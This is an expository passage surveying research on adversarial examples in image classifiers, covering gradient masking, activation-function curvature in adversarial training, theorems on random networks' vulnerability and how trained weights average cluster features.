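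On MNIST, with FGSM at ε = 0.25, a normally trained sigmoid network classified none of the perturbed digits correctly, and an adversarially trained one classified 81.7% correctly. A saturated network reached 94.4%, although it was trained without perturbed digits. A saturated convolutional network reached 98.5%.

Nayebi and Ganguli also found that saturated networks had a few very large weights among many small ones, and argued that such weights protect even a linear classifier. This part of their argument does not depend on saturation, because for a given ‖w‖₂, concentrating the weight in a few coordinates lowers ‖w‖₁, which reduces the effect of an l-infinity attack.

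Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own networks with the same penalty and at first saw the same effect. Under FGSM, the saturated sigmoid network kept an accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary network. But more than 98% of the entries in the saturated network's gradients were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM returned those images unchanged.

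Brendel and Bethge then computed the gradient with the sigmoids' pre-activations scaled down and applied the resulting perturbation to the original saturated network, which reduced its accuracy to 1.7%. In their saturated ReLU network, the softmax caused the problem, and scaling down its inputs reduced the accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%. They could not be certain that Nayebi and Ganguli's networks would fail in the same way, because they did not have the code.

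Fontana (2021) argues in *AND/OR Trade-off in Artificial Neurons* that whether saturation could work without the numerical problem depends on the size of the weights. If the sum of a unit's positive weights is large, a modest perturbation can move the unit from one flat end of the sigmoid to the other. In the rescaled unit above, a step of 0.4 changes z from 20 to −20 and the output from almost 1 to almost 0.

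Fontana kept the saturation but normalised each unit's positive weights to a sum of 1. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, a network with this and several other changes had 76.9% accuracy under FGSM and 66.1% under PGD, while an ordinary network had 0.2% under FGSM. The changes were tested together, so the contribution of the smaller weights is unknown. Another of the changes partly cancels the effect of the smaller weights, because the units apply a sigmoid to 8z, which is equivalent to multiplying all the weights by 8.

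### Gradient masking

Researchers call this failure gradient masking. The network looks robust because its gradient is uninformative, but harmful perturbations still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

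Some of these defences contained operations without a usable derivative. Athalye and colleagues kept these operations in the forward pass but replaced them with similar, differentiable functions to compute the gradient. Brendel and Bethge had earlier used scaled-down sigmoids on the same principle. Other defences made random changes to the input or the network, so each gradient was a noisy sample, and the attack averaged many of them. In defences that ran a long chain of computations, gradients vanished or exploded, so the attackers rewrote the problem to avoid differentiating through the chain.

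Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masking. A one-step attack should not do better than an iterative one, and an attack without access to the gradient should not do better than one with access. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because it can replace the image entirely. Random search should not find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. The rescaled sigmoid unit fails this last test, because a third of all random steps of length 0.4 in its two-dimensional input space cross the threshold, while FGSM does not move the input at all.

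Masking also misleads methods that estimate robustness without running an attack. The CLEVER score, for example, estimates a lower bound on the perturbation size needed to fool a network. Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that masking can push this estimate above the size that suffices, in which case it is not a lower bound. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and looks for a way to measure it without designing a new attack for each network.

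Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial training with PGD kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with an l-infinity budget of 0.031, and they did not think it masked gradients.

### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to compute the perturbation and then to update the weights. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) suspected in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that the jump in the ReLU's slope at zero harms both steps. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255, and tested it with 200-step PGD. The ReLU network classified 33.0% of the perturbed images correctly.

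To isolate the effect of the slope, one experiment kept the ReLU in the forward pass and replaced its slope with the smooth function s(10z) when computing gradients. Accuracy under attack rose to 34.5% when only the training attack used the smooth slope, to 35.8% when only the weight updates used it, and to 36.9% when both did. The smooth slope also strengthened a one-step attack on a normally trained ResNet-50, cutting the network's accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9%. The ReLU's own gradient therefore hides a little of the network's vulnerability from a one-step attack.

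Replacing the ReLU altogether helped more. The softplus with slope s(10z) reached 38.7% and SiLU 42.3%, with slightly better accuracy on unperturbed images. A smooth function that is zero for all negative z still reached 40.3%, so a gain does not require SiLU's negative outputs.

Singla and colleagues concluded that low curvature, rather than smoothness, reduces overfitting. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step attacks and compared its accuracy under attack on training images and on new ones. The gap was 33 points with a ReLU but only 4 with a leaky ReLU of k = 0.5, which also has a corner. Among smooth functions, the gap was 7 points for SiLU and 45 for z·tanh(z), which bends more sharply.

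Their intuition for this result is that a large g'' can make the output curve more strongly and bring harmful perturbations closer, because the Hessian of the output with respect to the input in a network with one hidden layer is a weighted sum of the matrices g''(z)wwᵀ of the individual units. Their results contradict a rule that robustness falls steadily with curvature, and they do not claim to have proved one. With the function z·s(αz), raising α from 0.5 to 10 raises the largest second derivative from 0.25 to 5. This increased the gap from 2 points to 39, but accuracy on new perturbed images also rose, from 45.2% to 50.6%. The less curved networks had a small gap largely because they fitted the training images badly.

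### Activation functions with adjustable curvature

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature much more finely, using a family of functions from *RCR-AF* (2025). In this family, the second derivative peaks at α/4 for the softplus (1/α)·log(1 + e^(αz)), at α/2 for z·s(αz), and at α for a third, more complicated function. All three approach the ReLU as α grows.

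Yu and colleagues ran experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two network architectures and three methods of adversarial training (TRADES, DAJAT and DKL). They tested the networks at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of diverse attacks meant to work despite gradient masking. The three functions gave different curves when accuracy under attack was plotted against α, but the curves nearly coincided for values below 15 when it was plotted against the largest second derivative. In every comparison, accuracy peaked when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10.

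These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with DAJAT:

| Activation | Largest g''(z) | Accuracy, unperturbed images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.7% | 54.6% |
| z·s(αz), α = 14 | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |
| ReLU | unbounded | 85.2% | 51.4% |

Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once. The three tuned functions' lead of about three points over GELU is probably real, because they finished within 0.3 points of one another. The exact limits of the range are less certain.

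Their explanation concerns curvature in the network's parameters, not in its input. For one unit, the second derivatives with respect to the weights form the matrix g''(z)xxᵀ, with the input x in place of w. In the Hessian of the loss, this term is multiplied by the prediction error, which stays large during much of adversarial training. A large g'' can therefore make the loss sharper, so that it rises quickly when the weights change. Earlier work associates sharp minima with poorer results on new data.

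Yu and colleagues found that this sharpness was also lowest when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, but they measured it in networks trained on unperturbed images. Sharpness also rose as the largest second derivative fell below 4, which a term proportional to g'' does not explain. They attribute the loss of accuracy below 4 to activation functions that are too close to linear for the network to learn complex patterns.

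The range of 4 to 10 cannot be a property of the activation function alone. Every function g_α in the family satisfies

g_α(z) = g₁(αz)/α

Suppose a unit has incoming weights w, bias b and an outgoing weight v to a unit in the next layer. Its contribution there is

v·g_α(w·x + b) = (v/α)·g₁(αw·x + αb)

so a unit with α = 1 can make the same contribution if its incoming weights and bias are α times larger and its outgoing weight is α times smaller. A SiLU network with suitably rescaled weights can thus imitate a network with z·s(14z) exactly. The two have the same output and gradient at every input, and the same adversarial examples, although their largest second derivatives are 0.5 and 7.

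The choice of α can therefore matter only through training, where the initial weights, the size of the updates and any penalty on large weights make some of these functions easier to reach than others. Rescaling also weakens the sharpness explanation. It divides the loss's second derivatives with respect to the incoming weights by α², so two networks with identical robustness can differ greatly in sharpness.

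The scale of the pre-activations matters too. ResNets use batch normalisation, which gives each unit's pre-activations a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a batch of images, then applies a learned rescaling. If the standard deviation were 2 instead, the range of 4 to 10 would become 2 to 5. About 98% of normally distributed pre-activations with a standard deviation of 1 fall in the central region where SiLU's slope is rising, compared with about 14% in the corresponding region for z·s(14z). At this scale, the best functions in the experiments look like a ReLU with a slightly rounded corner.

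Other experiments on CIFAR-10 are mostly consistent with this. Singla and colleagues found that z·s(αz) did best at the highest α they tried, where its largest second derivative is 5, and Xie and colleagues found that SiLU did worse than ReLU. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven functions and found none that beat ReLU on both perturbed and unperturbed images. The comparison used FGSM, so it is weak evidence about stronger attacks. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) found that, in models that rate image quality, smoother activations are a weak defence alone but can strengthen defences based on training.

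On ImageNet, Xie and colleagues found that SiLU, whose largest second derivative is 0.5, beat the softplus with slope s(10z), even though the softplus's largest second derivative, 2.5, is closer to the supposed optimum. Their data set, network and one-step training attack all differed from those of Yu and colleagues, and any of these differences could explain the reversal.

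## Networks of many units and the sum of their weight vectors

An attack on a network changes the pre-activations of all its first-layer units at once. Its effect on the output depends on how the rest of the network combines these units. In the simplest case, a two-layer network, there is one hidden layer of k units, and the output is a weighted sum of theirs:

f(x) = v₁g(z₁) + … + vₖg(zₖ), with zⱼ = wⱼ·x + bⱼ

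The number vⱼ is the readout weight of unit j. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient is

∇f = v₁g'(z₁)w₁ + … + vₖg'(zₖ)wₖ

Each unit contributes its weight vector to the gradient, multiplied by its readout weight and its slope. Only the slopes depend on the input x. With a single unit, a change in slope only moves the gradient along a fixed line. With many units, the slopes change by different amounts, which alters the relative weighting of the vectors and turns the gradient. The network's iso-response surfaces are perpendicular to the gradient, so they bend, even though those of each hidden unit are flat.

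The toy function x₁² + 2x₂², whose iso-response curves are ellipses, is a network of this kind. Its activation function is g(z) = z², its weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its readout weights are 1 and 2.

### An example with two ReLU units

Take two ReLU units without biases, one with weights (3, 4) and readout weight +1, the other with weights (4, −3) and readout weight −1. At the input (1, −0.5) their pre-activations are 1 and 5.5. Both units are active, the output is 1 − 5.5 = −4.5, and the gradient is

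(3, 4) − (4, −3) = (−1, 7)

which is parallel to neither weight vector. If the input moves by slightly more than 0.2 against the first weight vector, the first unit switches off. Only the second unit then contributes, and the gradient becomes (−4, 3), 45 degrees away from its earlier direction. The iso-response line for an output of −4.5 is straight on both sides of the first unit's threshold, and at the threshold it bends by the same 45 degrees.

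Suppose an attacker wants to raise the output to 0. Both units stay active along the direction (−1, 7), so the output rises at a constant rate and reaches 0 after a distance of 4.5/√50 ≈ 0.64. An attacker who wants to lower the output starts in the opposite direction, (1, −7), but the first unit switches off after a distance of 0.28. After that, the output falls fastest along (4, −3).

With an l2 budget of 0.5, a straight step along (1, −7) lowers the output to −7.27, and a straight step along (4, −3) lowers it to −7.00. The best perturbation, about (0.25, −0.43), lowers it to −7.79. It moves 0.2 against the first weight vector, which brings the first unit to its threshold, and uses the rest of the budget along (4, −3). Pushing the first unit below its threshold would use budget without changing the output.

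Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, proved that the best l2 perturbation of a two-layer ReLU network without biases has two parts if the input's l2 norm is at least as large as the perturbation budget. One part brings certain units to their thresholds. The other follows the sum of the active units' weight vectors, each scaled by its readout weight, after removing any component that would move the units at threshold. To use the formula, an attacker must know which units end up active, inactive or at threshold, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of units.

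### Deeper networks

In a network with L hidden layers, let the rows of the matrix W₁ be the weight vectors of the first layer, and define W₂ to W_L in the same way. Let D₁ to D_L be diagonal matrices that contain the slopes of the units in each layer, and let v be the list of readout weights. The chain rule gives

∇f = W₁ᵀD₁W₂ᵀD₂ … W_LᵀD_L v

Backpropagation computes this product from right to left. It multiplies the readout weights by the slopes of the last hidden layer, passes the result back through that layer's weights, multiplies by the slopes of the layer below, and so on down to the input.

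To extend the example, let the two ReLU units feed a second hidden layer, whose two units have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and readout weights of 1. The first layer outputs 1 and 5.5, so the second layer's pre-activations are 6.5 and −4.5, and only its first unit is active. Backpropagation multiplies the readout weights (1, 1) by the second layer's slopes, 1 and 0, to give (1, 0), and then by that layer's weights to give (1, 1). Both first-layer units are active, so the gradient is the sum of their weight vectors, (3, 4) + (4, −3) = (7, 1).

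The slopes of ReLU units are 0 or 1, so the slope matrices simply delete the inactive units from the product. As long as the active set stays the same, the product is constant and the network is exactly linear:

f(x) = ŵ·x + b̂

The vector ŵ is the effective weight vector of that region of input space. In the example, it is (7, 1), and the output is 7·1 + 1·(−0.5) = 6.5. Within the region, everything that holds for the weight vector of a single unit also holds for ŵ. This is no longer exact once the perturbation pushes any unit in any layer across its threshold.

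### The span of the first layer's weight vectors

The product for the gradient always begins with W₁ᵀ. Everything to the right of it multiplies out to a list of numbers c₁, …, cₖ, one for each of the k first-layer units, so

∇f = c₁w₁ + … + cₖwₖ

The coefficient cⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to unit j's pre-activation. In a two-layer network it equals vⱼg'(zⱼ), and in a deeper network it depends on all the later layers. In both cases the gradient is a weighted sum of the first layer's weight vectors, so it lies in their span.

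The same conclusion follows without calculus. The input enters the network only through the products wⱼ·x, so a perturbation of any size that is perpendicular to every first-layer weight vector leaves the output unchanged, whatever the later layers compute. Such a component adds to a perturbation's l2 norm without affecting the output. The best perturbation of Awasthi and colleagues therefore lies in the span of the weight vectors, even when it is too large to be predicted from the gradient at x. An l-infinity perturbation such as ε·sign(∇f) usually lies outside the span, but only its component within the span affects the output.

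The number of first-layer units limits the directions a gradient-based attack can take. With 100 units and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the gradient lies in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions. Random noise has on average only 13% of its squared length in that subspace.

If the first layer has as many linearly independent weight vectors as there are input coordinates, they span the whole input space, so the span does not restrict the direction of the gradient. This holds in the example, because any two weight vectors that are not parallel span the plane. It is also usually true of convolutional networks, which apply each filter, a small set of weights, at every position of the image. Each filter at each position counts as a separate unit with its own weight vector, so 64 filters on a 32 by 32 pixel color image make 65,536 units for 3,072 input coordinates. In such a network, the direction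 of the gradient depends on the coefficients cⱼ.

### How far an attack must go when the weights are random

The distance from x to a sign change of f is roughly |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ if the gradient stays nearly constant between the two points. Both |f(x)| and ‖∇f(x)‖₂ are predictable when the weights are random, as they are at the start of training, but neither has a general formula for an arbitrary network.

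In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021), Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues studied a two-layer network with n inputs and k hidden units. They drew the entries of each weight vector from a Gaussian with variance 1/n, so its length is close to 1, and set each readout weight to 1/√k or −1/√k at random. The input x has length √n, as it would if its entries were around 1 in size. Their argument compares the sizes of three quantities.

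The network's output is of order 1. Each pre-activation is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so each hidden unit's output is of order 1. A sum of k such outputs with random signs grows only as √k, because the terms mostly cancel, and the factor 1/√k in the readout weights brings the sum back to order 1.

The length of the gradient is also of order 1, again because k vectors of length about 1, added with random signs, have a sum of length about √k. More exactly, the mean square of the output is the average of g(Z)² for a standard normal number Z, and the mean squared length of the gradient is the average of g'(Z)². For a ReLU, both averages are 1/2, so the output and the gradient each have a typical size of 0.71.

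The second derivative is small. Along a direction fixed in advance, it is a sum of terms that each contain the squared component of wⱼ in that direction. This squared component is about 1/n, so the second derivative is also of order 1/n. But the attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights, so the argument needs a bound that holds for all directions at once. The number of essentially different directions grows exponentially with n, and the largest second derivative among them is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

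A step of length r therefore changes the gradient by at most about r/√n, so the gradient hardly changes as long as r is much smaller than √n, the length of the input. Since the output and the gradient are both of order 1, a step of constant length, about ‖x‖₂/√n, is enough to change the output's sign if it goes along the gradient when the output is negative, or against it when the output is positive. This step is about 1/√n of the input's length, which is 3.6% for an MNIST digit and 1.8% for a small colour image with 3,072 numbers. A random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it would have to be about as long as the input to change the sign.

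### Why crossing ReLU thresholds does little harm

The argument from second derivatives fails for a ReLU, whose slope jumps at the threshold. Bubeck and colleagues instead bounded the change in the gradient, using the fact that a short step switches only a small share of the units on or off.

A rough estimate for a network with n = 3,072 input coordinates and 10,000 hidden units shows how small this share is. A step of length 1 at right angles to x, in a direction chosen without regard to the weights, switches each unit on or off with a probability of about 1/(π√n), or 0.6%, so about 57 units switch. Their weight vectors enter the gradient with random signs and mostly cancel, so the gradient, which has length 0.71, changes by about 0.08. The function is therefore nearly linear along the step, even though the step crosses about 57 region boundaries. This suggests that the boundary crossings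 that *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reported for FGSM may matter little.

ReLU networks of this kind also have a direction that works for every input, up to its sign. Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof still holds if the attacker replaces the gradient by the sum of all the hidden units' weight vectors, weighted by their readout weights,

u = v₁w₁ + … + vₖwₖ

which does not depend on x. The gradient contains only the terms of the active units, about half of the total. The active and inactive halves of u are about equally long and nearly perpendicular, so u lies about 45 degrees from the gradient. An attacker who uses u has to go about √2 times as far. In the two-unit example, u is (−1, 7) and the gradient with the first unit off is (−4, 3), at the same angle for the same reason. Bubeck and colleagues relate this direction to the "universal" perturbations that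 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found in trained networks in 2017, single patterns that cause errors on many different images.

To check the theory, Bubeck and colleagues generated random networks and inputs and looked for the smallest step along the gradient that changed the output's sign. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and hidden units, they found such a step in every case. The step's size and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as n and k grew. The same was true of networks with up to six hidden layers, although deeper networks needed more inputs and units before the attack always succeeded.

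### Other widths, depths and activation functions

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first of these theorems in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for ReLU networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack is gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, so its path can bend. The proof needs only a lower bound on the gradient's length, which holds in these networks even if many units switch off. The output therefore changes steadily along the path, and its sign flips after a distance of about ‖x‖₂/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

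The theorem holds for any nonzero input, with high probability over the weights. Its explanation of adversarial perturbations therefore depends on the network rather than on the distribution of the images, unlike theories that assume images are spread evenly over the input space.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that layers narrow. Their result holds, for example, when the width of each layer is at most a fixed power of the width of any other, and a single gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. They split the difference between the gradients at two inputs into one term per layer. Each term contains the units that switch on or off in that layer, with the weights of the layers above and below on either side. How large these terms can be depends on the narrowest earlier layer,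 because that layer limits how many dimensions the image of a small ball around x can occupy, and so how many cases the proof has to cover. As stated, the proof requires layers far wider than those of real networks, so the experiments with small networks are useful separate evidence.

Adversarial vulnerability does not persist at unlimited depth, however. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a suitably wide random ReLU network with at least n³ layers computes an almost constant function on inputs of equal length, with probability at least 0.9. Each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between any two inputs. In wide layers, an angle of 90 degrees becomes about 71 degrees after one layer and 60 degrees after two. After enough layers, all inputs produce nearly the same pattern of activity and the same output sign. For an MNIST digit, n³ is about 480 million layers, so the theorem has little bearing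 on practical depths. How vulnerability changes between a fixed depth and n³ layers is unknown.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width that had kept earlier proofs from covering exponentially wide networks. They showed that for any fixed depth and widths that grow with n at any rate, one gradient step changes the sign of the output with probability approaching 1, so extreme width does not make these networks robust. The activation function needs little more than a derivative that is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial.

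Montanari and Wu's method also describes the gradient's direction. The slopes of the first layer depend on its weight vectors only through their components along x, which determine the pre-activations. The components perpendicular to x remain random. In a two-layer network, the gradient is therefore the sum of a part along x, of length about 1/√n, and a random part perpendicular to x, of length about 1. Montanari and Wu only had to show that the function is nearly linear along the gradient's direction, not everywhere around x.

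The scale of the input can still matter. If each unit outputs the larger of z − 1 and 0, and the input is much shorter than √n, all the pre-activations lie far below the threshold of 1, so a small perturbation does not change the network's output.

### Convolutional networks

These theorems assume fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer below. Two recent papers extend them to convolutional networks.

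*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses the symmetry of random weights. At each position, a convolutional network receives a short list of numbers, its channels. Rotating the lists at all positions in the same way is equivalent to replacing the first-layer weights with others that are equally likely. With an odd activation function (g(−z) = −g(z)), negating the input negates the output. The output is therefore nonnegative for at least half of all rotations and nonpositive for at least half. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to any set that contains half of them, so a small rotation of the input is usually enough to change the output's sign.

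With odd activations, this result holds for any depth and width, and only the first layer has to be convolutional and random. Daniely proved it for ReLU networks of constant depth. The argument doesn't give the direction in which to move the input. The relevant dimension is the number of channels, and a colour photograph has only three per pixel, far too few for the bound to be meaningful.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that one gradient step can also flip the sign of a convolutional network's output. The distance depends on the total number n of input values, and is again about ‖x‖₂/√n if most input values are not close to zero. The proof shows that, with high probability, the output is at most some constant A in absolute value, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3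 within a distance of 2A/C from x. The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 within that distance, so following the gradient for a distance of 2A/C changes the output by at least 4A/3, which is enough to flip its sign. A slightly longer argument proves the result for a single step.

The hard part is bounding the change in the gradient, because a convolution reuses the same few random weights at every position. Daniely and Mehalel split the signal into spatial frequencies. A convolution acts on each frequency separately, so they could apply standard results about random matrices to one frequency at a time.

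Their theorem requires a smooth activation function, though they conjecture that it holds for ReLU too. The theorem also assumes that the number of channels does not increase too much from layer to layer. Image networks often go from three channels to 64 in the first layer, which may be too large an increase.

The distance ‖x‖₂/√n is essentially the smallest that any such theorem could guarantee. For a single linear unit with random weights, the distance from x to the threshold is |w·x|/‖w‖₂, which is typically about ‖x‖₂/√n.

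| Work | Network | Width | Activation function | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fully connected, fixed depth | each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | gradient flow |
| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer | less than exponential in n; for ReLU also somewhat more than n | smooth or ReLU | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fully connected, fixed depth | no layer exponentially wider than another | ReLU | one gradient step |
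| Montanari and Wu | fully connected, fixed depth | any that grows with n | almost any | one gradient step |
| Daniely | convolutional; any depth if odd, fixed depth if ReLU | almost any | odd or ReLU | none, existence only |
| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, fixed depth | channels may not increase much | smooth, not ReLU | one gradient step |

### Gradient length and the number of inputs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, at the start of training, the l1 norm of the gradient grows as √n, where n is the number of inputs. This follows because the gradient's l2 norm does not depend on n. Their proof counts paths through the network. The derivative of the output with respect to one input is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it, or zero if it passes through an inactive unit.

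The usual initialisation for ReLU networks gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. Averaging the squared derivative over the weights cancels the products of different paths. About half the units are inactive, which removes the factor of 2, so each unit along a path contributes a factor of one over its number of inputs. The product of these factors is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output follows that path, if the walk moves to each of a unit's inputs with equal probability. Every walk ends at an input, so the probabilities of all paths add up to 1, however the units are connected.

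The gradient's average squared length is therefore constant. If all inputs have similar connections to the output, this constant is spread evenly over n coordinates. Each derivative is then of order 1/√n, and the sum of the derivatives' absolute values is of order √n.

Average pooling, which replaces a small patch of values with their mean, is an exception because its weights are fixed. Averaging over separate groups of four values passes a quarter of each derivative back to each member of the group, which halves the gradient's length. The theorems also do not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply.

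They also tested how well the gradient predicts vulnerability after training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of adversarial training and with gradient penalties, then attacked them with PGD. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, regardless of training method. So for perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, the first-order effect accounts for most of the damage.

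### What random weights leave open about trained ones

A sign change in a random network is not an error, since the network has not learned any labels. The theorems show that its output is sensitive, but a trained network has weights that someone chose to make the output large and correct on real images. For a ReLU network without biases, f(x) = ∇f(x)·x, so the estimated distance to a sign change is

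|f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ = ‖x‖₂·|cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the gradient and the input. With random weights the cosine is about 1/√n, which is why the distance is so short. Training could in principle turn the gradient towards the input and make the cosine much larger. For a single unit whose weight vector points along x, the cosine is 1 and the nearest sign change is as far away as the zero input.

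Bartlett and colleagues left open whether random networks, which are nearly linear, stay that way after training. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on networks of two to eight layers, trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They rescaled each image to a length of 28, for which the theory for random weights predicts an adversarial example at a distance of about 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found one within a few times that distance. Training had increased the distance somewhat, but it was still a small fraction of the image's length.

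Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 theorem by Vardi and colleagues on two-layer ReLU networks that classify all their training examples correctly. If there are at most about √n examples, gradient training leads to networks that are not robust. For a small colour image √n is only 55, so the theorem does not cover ordinary training sets.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, the loss gradient became shorter on the training images but longer on the test images, and the gap grew as √n. They suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the gradient properties they had before training. If so, the theorems on random weights may describe a trained network's behaviour better on new images than on training images.

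Adversarial training shows that not every choice of weights makes a network vulnerable. The theorems apply to most random weights, but training can reach weights to which they don't apply. The theorems predict only the size of the perturbation, because its direction is almost entirely random when the weights are random. In a trained network, the direction depends on where training has moved the weight vectors.

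## Where trained weight vectors point

The input gradient of a two-layer network is a weighted sum of its first-layer weight vectors. A perturbation that follows this gradient can therefore resemble an object only if the weight vectors or their weighted sum does. The weight vectors start as random noise, and gradient descent changes them only by adding weighted sums of the training inputs.

Suppose the network receives a training input x with label y = 1 or −1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). One step of gradient descent with step size η adds

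η·s(−y·f(x))·y·vⱼ·g'(zⱼ)·x

to the weight vector of hidden unit j, where s is the sigmoid and vⱼ is the unit's readout weight. Everything before the final x is a single number, so the step moves the weight vector parallel to the training input. After many steps, the weight vector is its initial value plus a weighted sum of training inputs. A ReLU unit learns only from inputs that activate it. Those whose label has the same sign as vⱼ pull the weight vector towards themselves, the others push it away, and both effects fade as the network becomes confident.

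### Clustered data and averaged weights

Suppose the data form 100 clusters in 100 dimensions, and the centre of cluster i is 10 units along axis i. The first 50 clusters have label 1 and the other 50 have label −1. Two ReLU units can classify the centres. The first has a weight of 0.1 on each of the first 50 coordinates and a readout weight of 1, so its weight vector points along the average of the positive centres. The second has a weight of 0.1 on each of the other 50 coordinates and a readout weight of −1. At the first centre, (10, 0, …, 0), the output is 1.

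An attacker now lowers each of the first 50 coordinates by 0.1 and raises each of the others by 0.1. The first unit's pre-activation falls from 1 to 0.5, the second unit's rises from 0 to 0.5, and the output reaches 0. The perturbation has an l2 length of only 1, although the nearest centre with the other label is 14.1 away. These small changes add up because the network is sensitive to all 100 cluster directions at once. With k clusters at distance R from the origin, this perturbation length is R/√k.

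A different network has one unit per cluster, with a weight of 0.2 on that cluster's axis and a bias of −1. At the first centre, one unit outputs 1 and the other 99 have a pre-activation of −1, so small changes to the other coordinates don't affect the output. The output becomes negative only after a perturbation longer than 7.1, which is half the distance to the nearest centre with the other label. This length does not depend on k. The biases are essential because without them the 50 negative units are exactly at their thresholds, and an attacker can activate them all together.

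The table compares these networks after scaling each one to output 1 and −1 at the centres. The last column gives the sum of the squares of all weights and biases, with the two layers balanced to minimise this sum.

| Network | Shortest perturbation that changes the sign | Sum of squared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two units along the two averages | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| One unit per cluster, no biases | 1.4 | 20 |
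| One unit per cluster, with biases | 7.1 | 204 |

Once a ReLU network classifies every training example correctly, gradient flow on the logistic loss turns its parameters towards a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest parameters that give every example an output of at least 1 with the right sign. For a single linear unit, the smallest such parameters would also maximise robustness, since the distance to the threshold is |z|/‖w‖₂. With a hidden layer, minimising the parameters can conflict with maximising robustness, and in the table the network with the smallest parameters is the least robust.

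Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that this conflict occurs in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. Their training points have length √n, where n is the number of input coordinates, and are nearly perpendicular to one another. A network with one unit per point, like the one in the last row, can classify them so that only a perturbation of order √n changes the output's sign. Yet every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow can converge to is vulnerable to a much shorter perturbation, of order √(n/m) for m training points. This perturbation is a multiple of the sum of all training points, each multiplied by its label.

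The theorem does not cover new inputs. Its limit on training set size may matter less, since Vardi and colleagues found in experiments that the same perturbation changed the labels of almost all examples even when examples far outnumbered input coordinates.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the theorem to new inputs and larger training sets. They assumed k clusters whose centres have length √n and are nearly perpendicular. The training set must include examples from every cluster, and a fixed share of the clusters must have each label. Gradient flow then reaches a network that classifies new examples correctly, but a perturbation of order √(n/k) changes the sign for nearly all of them, although a network exists that withstands perturbations of up to √n/8. If training reaches a low loss, the result holds for any initial weights and any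 number of hidden units, so widening the network does not help.

The harmful perturbation is a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. Apart from its sign, it does not depend on the input or the particular network, so in this setting one pattern fools the network on many inputs, as well as other networks trained on the same data. Frei and colleagues also consider a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. When the clusters are tight, changing its answer takes a perturbation of order √n, so the vulnerability is not inevitable for such data.

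These proofs describe where training ends up, but not what the individual weight vectors look like. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that under gradient descent from a small random start, the weight vector of every positive unit approaches a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and likewise for negative units and centres. The resulting network is the one in the first row of the table, with many copies of each unit. Its robust radius is smaller than the best possible by a factor of order √k.

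The proof keeps the readout weights fixed and requires the input dimension to be at least of order k¹⁰ for k clusters, which is ten billion when k is ten. But Li and colleagues found the same averages in a network they trained on ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, so the dimension requirement probably comes more from the method of proof than from the phenomenon.

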